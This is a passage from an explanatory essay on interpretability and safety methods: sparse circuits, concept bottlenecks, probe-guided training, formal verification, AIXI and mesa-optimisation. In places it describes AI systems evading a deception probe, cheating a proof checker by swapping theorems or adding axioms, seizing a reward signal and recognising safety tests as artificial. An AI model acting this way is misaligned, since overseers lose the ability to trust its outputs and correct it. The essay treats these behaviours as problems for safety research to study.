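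The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons represent cars, cats and contracts, shows why this might help. A unit that detects cars needs one connection, because the arrow for cars, (1, 0), uses only the first neuron. The units for cats and contracts need two each, which makes five in total. If each concept had its own neuron, three connections would be enough. Ordinary training doesn't reward using fewer connections, but when developers provide many neurons and limit the number of connections, separate neurons become the better arrangement.

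Training adjusts the weights in the usual way, but after every step the computer keeps only the largest weights in each block and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps starts at 100% and shrinks over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 is still nonzero at the end. A weight that was set to zero can become nonzero again if a later adjustment makes it large enough.

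The researchers trained these networks on Python code and devised 20 small tasks, in each of which the network chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the network has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, because different commands can follow each.

To find the circuit for a task, a search procedure switches off as many of the network's parts as it can by fixing each of them at its average value, so that it no longer responds to the input. The search looks for the smallest set of working parts that still gives the right continuation a typical probability of about 86%. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit and left everything else running, the network did badly at the task. At the same level of performance, these circuits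 were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

### Closing a quotation and counting brackets

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A much later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text.

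Some invented numbers show how the copying works. Suppose the first neuron gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of the ten words after it a score of 0. Attention turns a score s into a share proportional to eˢ. Since e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, the mark gets 148/158, or about 94%, of the attention. If the second neuron is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the words, the attention layer outputs +0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one. A positive output makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative output a single one.

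An engineer can follow every step of this, as with a written rule. But Gao and colleagues examined only three tasks this closely. They chose those tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The four main components of the quotation circuit also have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them.

Another circuit gives better evidence that such understanding is useful. It closes a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The network marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over everything it has read so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that this method must fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 20 symbols give an average of 0.1, but among 40 symbols they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. When the researchers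 gave the complete network long nested lists, it did start to leave out the second bracket. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, which tests on short lists would have missed.

### What the restriction costs

A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If the ordinary network cost $10 million to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

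Part of the reason is that AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think sparse networks can never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way.

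They also had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists both the cost and the limit on size. Within that range, though, enlarging a network without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and offers no guarantee that it will extend to more capable systems.

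One way around this drawback is to use a sparse network to help interpret an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing network with four layers, and added *bridges*, which translate the activity of each into the activity of the other at every layer. Training also required that either network could take over from the other partway through and make nearly the same predictions. They then gave the ordinary network text that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse network, they changed the part that represents the type of mark from double to single, translated that change across the bridge, and applied it to the ordinary network. Its probability of writing a single closing mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

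They suggest building bridges only for a narrow set of situations that matter for safety, such as when a model might deceive someone, which would take much less work than explaining everything. Leo Gao, in a note on the project titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes having to train a new model as a downside of the method that the team accepts because the circuits come out so clean.

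### Does a small circuit show what the network does?

A search that can switch off thousands of parts may find a combination that works by accident. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on children's stories and found that sparse networks usually did have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, writing "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. There was no reason for the network to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", needed about ten parts.

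In another test, the network had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about one male and one female. Many of the circuits he found failed completely when both people were the same sex, presumably because they picked the pronoun opposite to the second person's sex. The full network was right 81% of the time on those sentences, so it must have worked differently. An engineer who trusted one of these circuits would have had an explanation of the network that was easy to understand but wrong.

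Drori blames the search and thinks his results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. He also switched parts off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI fixed them at their average value. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but he suspects that using averages would have been more faithful. A commenter suggested switching off random or deliberately awkward combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts. A circuit that works only because two missing parts cancel each other out would fail this test.

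Another way to avoid the problem is to study single weights instead of searching for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least three quarters of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse network passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in a small ordinary language model. In a fairer comparison, between two networks of the same design that Drori had trained, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the other. Sparse training therefore produces a larger share of weights that can be explained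 this way, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short explanation. Even a successful rule describes when a weight matters without explaining what it does.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricted neuron activity instead of connections. Its small network, also trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each layer of neurons, and only eight of them can be active at a time. An AI system wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which passages would activate that neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. The sparse network needed layers of neurons eight times as wide as the ordinary network's.

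Korznikov and colleagues could also check the tools that other researchers use on ordinary networks, because they knew exactly which neurons produced each layer's output. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the arrows found by a sparse autoencoder matched the real ones at 0.47 on average. A method closely related to the one Lindsey and colleagues used scored 0.71. Nanda had complained that nobody has a correct account of a large network to compare such tools with. A readable network provides such an account, at least at this small size.

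### Sending the computation through named concepts

After sparse training, people still have to work out what each part of the network represents. In a *concept bottleneck*, developers choose some of the meanings in advance. A bank could train its network to estimate "steady income" and "existing debts" from an application, then base the decision on only those estimates.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to text. They work for Guide Labs, and their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built software that extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion words and word fragments of training text. The model has to pass its conclusions through a layer for these concepts before it chooses a word. Since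 no list covers everything, there is also a channel for concepts without names, and a remainder. The score for each possible word y is a sum,

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the part that the model attributes to no concept. Suppose football contributes 2.0 to the score for "goal", law contributes −0.3, and the remainder is 0.5. The score is 2.2, and without football it would be 0.2. This prediction is exact because the model really does compute the score by adding these numbers. A probe on an ordinary network gives no such assurance, because it can detect information that the network never uses.

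Guide Labs reports a far smaller penalty for readability than OpenAI does. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the weights. When the company compared models with and without the layer across a thousandfold range of computing, the loss in performance did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. These results come from the company that developed the method. If other groups confirm them, they will be the best support so far for Aragam's claim.

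But a concept can encode information that its name doesn't suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Training may set the concept's strength at 0.9 for reports of men's matches and 0.7 for reports of women's. If "sports" then raises the score for "he", the sum correctly shows how much the concept contributed, but nobody would guess from the label that part of the contribution was about gender. The bank's "steady income" concept could also encode an applicant's race in this way.

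The concept layer also comes after the main body of the network, which is an opaque transformer. So an auditor can learn that "football" led to "goal" without learning how the model concluded that the text was about football. Madsen and colleagues accept this. They promise reliable answers to specific questions about an output, but don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Using the reading tools during training

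Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea, proposes intervening in the learning process, an approach it calls *intentional design*. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on arithmetic problems solved in pirate speech. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Before updating the weights, the developers could use a sparse autoencoder to estimate how much the update would strengthen each feature. The features included some for pirate speech and one for phrases beginning with "So". The developers could then let the model learn the arithmetic and reject the other changes.

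Deleting the pirate part of each adjustment does not work, because the examples still reward pirate speech and the network learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms let developers choose what a network learns from each example, though so far they shape only fairly simple behaviour. Eventually, an AI system with a set of written principles might make that choice for every example.

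The main objection is that training a model against a tool for reading it can ruin the tool. Suppose developers have a probe that detects when a model is making things up, and they train the model to lower the probe's score. The score falls if the model stops inventing facts, but it falls just as much if the model keeps inventing them and represents this in a form the probe misses. The developers could end up with a dishonest model and a detector that no longer works. This would also undermine Amodei's plan to use interpretability as an independent test of finished models.

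Goodfire agrees that simple versions of the method fail in this way. In its work on invented facts, it attached the probe to a frozen copy of the model, which reads the text written by the model in training. Training can't directly alter the copy's internal activity, so the model can lower the probe's score only by writing something different. According to Goodfire, this setup kept working over billions of tokens (words or parts of words) of training. To the company's surprise, the probe could still detect invented facts inside the trained model too.

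This is a good answer for invented facts, because people can check whether statements are true and so notice if the probe stops working. A hidden aim is harder to check, and a capable model might learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy too. Goodfire also suggests using tools that need little compute during training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It acknowledges that its solutions are hypothetical and that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent things, so a model that evades one might evade others.

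This objection applies less to sparse training. It penalises every connection equally, whatever its function, so it doesn't reward a network for disguising a particular kind of thought.

### Between the opposing camps

All these researchers accept that a capable system has to learn most of what it knows. Goodfire says it does not want to write networks by hand or build human rules of thumb into them, and even the names of Guide Labs' concepts came from an automated process. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to what 1a3orn and Byrnes expect.

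They also agree with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that it is a mistake to accept whatever works and try to make sense of it later. Limiting the number of connections restricts how a network can be built, like the rule that every loop in a program must declare its length. But the limit guarantees only that there are few connections, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether people can read the result.

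None of these methods gives a network the separate, written objective that Yudkowsky wanted. If a sparse network has goals, somebody would have to find them among its circuits. In a comment on leogao's 2025 post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale, since the circuitry for a model's "high-level goals and principles" presumably involves far more than the two neurons and two attention channels used to close a quotation.

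## The case for checking outputs instead of understanding the system

Some researchers propose to leave the AI opaque and check what it produces. Nobody would then have to find the model's goals, so Kokotajlo's question would matter less. The AI would have to supply a proof that each program or plan is acceptable, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. If the check failed, nobody would use the output. Yudkowsky accepted a limited version of this in 2013, when he said he would hardly worry about an opaque component that only suggested mathematical proofs. Others want to extend the approach to software, machinery and much of what powerful AI systems do.

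### Why a proof is easier to check than to find

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement must be an axiom, which people accept without proof, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. One such rule allows B if the list already contains A and "if A then B". To check a proof, a program goes down the list and compares each line with the rules, without needing to know why anybody chose those steps. Finding a proof means choosing the lines, and with ten plausible choices for each line, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 lines.

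Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much easier to recognise than to find. They note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. People can fully understand a program that short, even if they understand neither the proof nor the AI that found it.

The AI's motives don't affect whether its proof passes the check. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that even the most intelligent system can't prove a false theorem. This holds as long as the axioms are sound and the checker and its computer work correctly.

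People also have to trust that the theorem matches what they meant. Suppose they ask for a program that sorts a list and specify only that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

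An AI that can edit files could also cheat by replacing the theorem with an easier one or adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes precautions for Lean, a widely used language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The AI works in an isolated area, and a separate audit identifies the axioms its proof depends on.

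### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

In the 1990s, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want to extend this idea to hardware, so that a machine physically can't act until a secure chip has checked the proof.

The proposal's example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. In the proposed world, the design software would not release a design without a proof that it was safe for people. The DNA machine would not run without one either, and the drones would not take off. Chips in data centres would not run uncertified AI programs.

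AI systems would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make sure nothing was missing from it.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, a neural network would discover how to do a task, and other software would turn its method into ordinary code, as Michaud and Liao's team did with binary addition. They do not expect most of the finished systems to be neural networks, whose insides they consider too messy to verify easily. The plan depends on whether ordinary programs can do what networks do. But they also describe a less demanding arrangement, in which an opaque AI stays in use and has to prove that each action it recommends is safe.

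### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three parts. The world model, which is separate from anything the AI has learned for itself, describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

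Suppose an opaque AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank can hold 100 cubic metres and now contains 50. According to the world model, the town uses between 4 and 10 cubic metres an hour, the pump adds 8 an hour when it is on, and flows are steady within each hour. The specification requires that the tank never overflow and always keep at least 20 cubic metres in reserve for fires.

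Electricity is expensive for the next few hours, so the AI proposes to leave the pump off for two hours and then run it for four. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest levels the tank could reach by the end of each hour. The lowest levels, if the town uses 10 every hour, are 40, 30, 28, 26, 24 and 22. The highest, if it uses 4 every hour, are 46, 42, 46, 50, 54 and 58. All of these are between 20 and 100, so the plan passes. If the AI had proposed to leave the pump off for three hours, the level could have fallen to 18 by the end of the fourth hour, and the verifier would have rejected the plan.

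The verifier doesn't need to know how the AI found its plan. With ten pumps and 24 hours there are about 10⁷² possible schedules, but the verifier only has to check the one the AI proposes. In this simple case it can calculate the limits itself. For a large network of pipes and valves it might not be able to, and the AI would have to supply a proof of the limits.

The approval is only as reliable as the world model. If a main bursts and 20 cubic metres escape in the third hour, the approved plan could leave only 8 in the tank at the end of that hour. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simple backup controller when the readings no longer fit the model. The specification can also be too weak. It has no rule against wearing out the pump, so a plan that switched the pump on and off every hour could pass.

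A guarantee in their sense need not be a proof. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary tests are near the bottom. They want at least level 8, which includes automated testing that measures how many of the possible situations remain untested.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems before they acted in fields such as transport and energy. According to t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren*, a 2024 German report on the programme, such gatekeepers were purely hypothetical, and existing verification methods worked only for fairly small systems.

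*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) announced two of the nine teams that would try the approach on practical problems. One team planned to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted AI methods for this because nobody could guarantee that the methods were safe.

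That November, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop special AI systems for the programme, because ordinary ones would soon have most of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof.

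ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI to the public than a general chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that plan rested on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also gives a political reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

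The results that ARIA highlighted in mid-2026 were preparatory. One team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and identified promising uses for verified AI. ARIA was still building and testing the main tools, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's change of direction is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work, because ARIA gave up on the idea before anyone had tried it at scale. The best evidence for machine-checked outputs comes from programming and mathematics.

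### Programs and theorems that come with proofs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of the 3,029 in Dafny, 44% of the 2,334 in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% of the 7,141 in Lean. Dafny does many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the difference, though the sets of tasks also differed. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny code, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

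A success rate of 27% is useful only because the checker identifies which programs are correct, so a user can discard the failures and try again. If the attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. In practice, a model that fails on a specification once will often fail on it again, so the actual figure would be lower.

Later projects have been much larger. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote and verified a collection of security programs, and an automatic prover established 49,280 separate claims about them. The developers also ran 1,600 tests. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that agents took six weeks to move a verified compiler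 (a compiler translates source code into machine instructions) into Lean. The original took people six years, but the agents had a finished design to start from.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro listed encrypted messaging among the problems worth solving first. By June 2026, Tegmark's foundation had joined a project to verify the protocol behind the messaging app Signal (Lean FRO, 2026). In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core of the protocol, proving its main cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions.

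ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people worked with several models to turn Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs and flagged 1% of the code for people to recheck. The whole job took four weeks. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved the copy insecure both times. This was a good test of the specification, because one that was too weak might have let the bugs through.

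DeepMind's announcement puts the proof at over three million lines, but Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* counts 6.5 million, of which 1.2 million are about the protocol and 5.3 million about the machine code. Libnanews' *Signal* puts the part that people have to trust, the specification and the description of the machine, at about 26,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that part in 72 hours, while reading all 6.5 million lines would take about nine years of full-time work.

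The proof assumes that the lowest-level cryptographic components work as specified. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof covers only a small test program for conversations between two people, not Signal's whole code library. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind, who thinks there is "a long distance to go" before the method covers all software.

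Mathematics suits this approach even better, because checking a proof doesn't require a model of a machine or of the world. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, many of them with Lean proofs. Mathematicians can accept a result with a Lean proof without knowing anything about the AI model, once they have confirmed that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about. They still have to read the other manuscripts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

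### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Computer instructions follow exact rules that engineers chose. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no comparable, complete set of rules that a prover could use. Even if they did, he adds, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. He writes that engineers have understood this for decades, and is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed it.

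Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks some of the proposed proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Ben Goertzel, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, made an earlier version of the objection, that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

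Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics appears to be completely accurate under some conditions, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

They also say that a world model can allow for its own mistakes. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε in each step, a plan that provably stays safe for n steps in the model stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error each hour, the guarantee is 97.6% for a day, but only about 0.02% for a year. The system may still run safely all year, but the proof no longer gives much reason to expect it. This is one reason to approve plans for short periods and check again. Somebody still has to estimate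 ε from experience, so the difficulty Dickson describes remains.

Their broader reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. That is a fair reason to prefer the method to alternatives such as testing, but it doesn't answer Dickson, who disputes the claim that the method can give strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well. However, such a model might exist only as unreadable weights inside that AI. The verifier's task is also harder than the attacker's, because it requires accounting for every way things could go wrong, not just finding one plan that works.

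In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied to Dickson that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. A commenter who strongly supports proof-carrying code still found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". Computer chips provide some evidence for both sides. Engineers designed them to treat messy voltages as exact zeros and ones, which makes proofs possible, yet chip designers prove only small parts of a design correct and test the rest by simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical behaviour.

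### From DNA machines to conversation

The method works best when people can state exactly what would count as a failure. For example, a computer must not let anyone in without valid credentials, and a DNA synthesis machine must not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens. The second rule needs no theory of the human body, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection doesn't apply to it, but it doesn't stop the machine from making a pathogen that isn't on the list.

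Dalrymple and colleagues suggest uses ranging from translating code between programming languages to medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. For code translation, the specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one. For medical diagnosis, the world model would have to describe human physiology and disease.

They admit that open conversation is hard to check. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether "take two tablets" is harmful depends on the person's weight, what else they have taken, and whether they follow the advice. A designer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but finding out what it believes brings back the problems of interpretability. A third option is to measure something simpler, such as whether an answer mentions a dose above the legal limit, but a capable AI could learn to pass that test and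 still give bad advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people's behaviour by listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring safety in every case. The water tank's model treats the town this way, allowing it to use any amount between 4 and 10 cubic metres. But a person might do almost anything after reading an AI's answer, so if the model allowed for all of it, no answer would pass. Narrowing the list would require a good theory of how people respond to what they read.

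Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who offered only verified tools could not compete with those who offered generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim their approach replaces the others either, and recommend pursuing it alongside testing and interpretability.

### What people would still have to understand

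If AI systems write nearly all the proofs, most of what can still go wrong is in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Ammann wants people to examine these especially carefully, and ARIA is funding tools to help them find unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also asks who decides how much risk is acceptable, which can't be settled with a proof checker.

Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should ideally be readable too. They think this may be much easier than making the AI readable, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays it well. Similarly, anyone who knows the town can judge whether 4 to 10 cubic metres an hour is realistic without knowing how the AI chose its schedule.

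A medical adviser's world model would have to contain a great deal of detailed knowledge, and Byrnes and 1a3orn expect such knowledge to be unreadable in any form. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be a general AI.

They suggest that language models could write the world model as a program for experts to audit. People might find the program readable because the language models learned from human code. But if the same AI wrote both the world model and the plan, a mistake or deliberate distortion in the model could let a dangerous plan pass the check, much as a carelessly written model did with the controller that never braked.

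## Whether goals can stay readable when knowledge is learned

Many people who have given up on reading an AI's world model still hope to read its goals. A machine more intelligent than its builders will know things they don't, but its objective could still fit on one line. Wyeth suggests in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that a complicated program may be about as safe as a simple one if both optimise the same thing. Builders could then let the machine learn the facts about tyres in training, as Byrnes's dilemma requires, and write only the objective and the decision procedure themselves.

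For this to work, the written objective must still mean what its author intended when the machine applies it to knowledge it has learned. The learned part must also supply beliefs without pursuing goals of its own.

### AIXI: a vast world model and a one-line goal

The clearest example of the separation is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) built it from two existing theories. Decision theory specifies what an agent should do if it knows the true probabilities, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction gives a way to forecast a sequence from an unknown source. AIXI uses Solomonoff's theory to supply the probabilities that decision theory requires.

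At each step AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. If it has only one step left to plan, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) · r(q, a),

where the sum covers every program q that reproduces all the observations and rewards so far, ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and r(q, a) is the reward that the program predicts for a. With more steps left, AIXI also works out its best response to everything it might observe next, and adds up the rewards to the end.

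Suppose AIXI faces two levers and only two programs fit its experience. The first program is 10 bits long and predicts a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The second is 12 bits long and predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so their shares are 80% and 20%. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right. AIXI pulls the left lever and gets nothing. That rules out the first program, so it pulls the right lever next. As with Yudkowsky's agent and the cheese, its goal stayed the same when its beliefs changed.

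*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the weighted collection of programs AIXI's "world model" and explains that AIXI sets the upper limit on one formal measure of intelligence, the average reward an agent earns across all computable worlds when simpler worlds count for more. Nobody can run AIXI, and even Hutter's time-limited version needs on the order of t·2^l steps to outdo every agent limited to time t and space l. If l is 1,000, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹. Practical approximations are far weaker. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that one of them learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

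AIXI therefore shows that the separation makes sense mathematically. But its goal is easy to write only because it concerns a number in AIXI's own input. If its owners gave it a reward for each person it protected, it would choose whatever action brought the most reward, which might be to seize control of the reward signal.

To make AIXI care about the people themselves, its designer would have to find the people in each of the programs in its world model. A program can generate the right observations in any way, and it may have no part that represents a person. One researcher who works on AIXI considers this the very hard part, because arbitrary programs are such a rich language for expressing beliefs. A designer could choose a more limited language, but would then have to show that this language can still describe the world well enough.

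### When every written line is correct

A program that protects a village of 120 people from a flood might have a learned world model and a learned concept of "safe". The hand-written part is short. It predicts the outcome of each available action, counts the people the concept classifies as safe in each outcome, and takes the action with the highest count.

Action A evacuates 100 people, and the concept marks 100 as safe. Action B sedates everyone in the village and leaves them in bed. The concept marks 120 as safe, perhaps because people resting quietly in the training examples were nearly always safe. The program picks B. An auditor who checks the written lines will find no mistake, because the program counts correctly and picks the larger number.

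Testing the concept might not help much. Suppose it scores 999 in 1,000 actions correctly but gives the other one a falsely high score, above every correct score. If the errors are independent, a program that considers ten actions has about a 1% chance of including at least one with a false score. For a program that considers 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. The program picks the action with the highest score, so it will choose a falsely scored action whenever there is one. A concept that is good enough when a program has few options may therefore be dangerous when it has many.

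Supporters of the separation can reply that the auditor only needs to understand one concept, safety, rather than a billion, and could study it with the tools researchers use on trained networks. But the concept of safety probably depends on many others, such as health, consent and what people want, so the auditor may have to understand much of the world model too.

A program can also go wrong when its concepts are sound. Suppose its objective is to maximize the number of people who are safe in the real world, and its concept of "safe" is correct. But according to its world model, the village is a simulation whose operators will protect 1,000 real people if the program opens the floodgates. Since evacuating a simulated village would save no real people, the program opens the gates. If the village is real, people drown.

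The program doesn't have to be certain of this. If it assigns a 10% probability to the simulation, opening the gates is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 and evacuating is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. The designer could cap the count at 120 people, the population of the village, which would reduce the value of opening the gates to 12. This version of the protection against Pascal's mugging works while the false belief is weak. At 50%, opening the gates is worth 60 even with the cap, and evacuating is worth 50.

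The person who raised the problem of simulations in the debate over Byrnes's dilemma added that it disappears if the builders are confident that the world model is true. Another participant thought that trained networks probably wouldn't acquire such a strange belief. But some models already show a milder version of the problem, since they apparently recognise safety tests as artificial. Builders would need to read at least a system's objective and its beliefs about its own situation.

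### How training can produce a second objective

In both examples the learned part only supplied beliefs. Learned content could also contain goals, as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains in its account of inner optimisation. The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer searched for a design that works, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimiser.

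Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well. Inner optimisation occurs when the network it finds is also an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*.

Their example is an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Its developers reward it for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would behave identically in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things would skilfully find its way to a red object instead of a door.

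Reading the training code would not reveal which agent the developers have. If θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the behaviour they produce, training looks for

θ* = argmax E[O(π_θ)],

the weights whose behaviour has the highest expected score on the developers' objective O. This expression scores behaviour only, so it says nothing about any objective inside the network. A developer can understand every term and still not know whether the agent seeks doors or red things.

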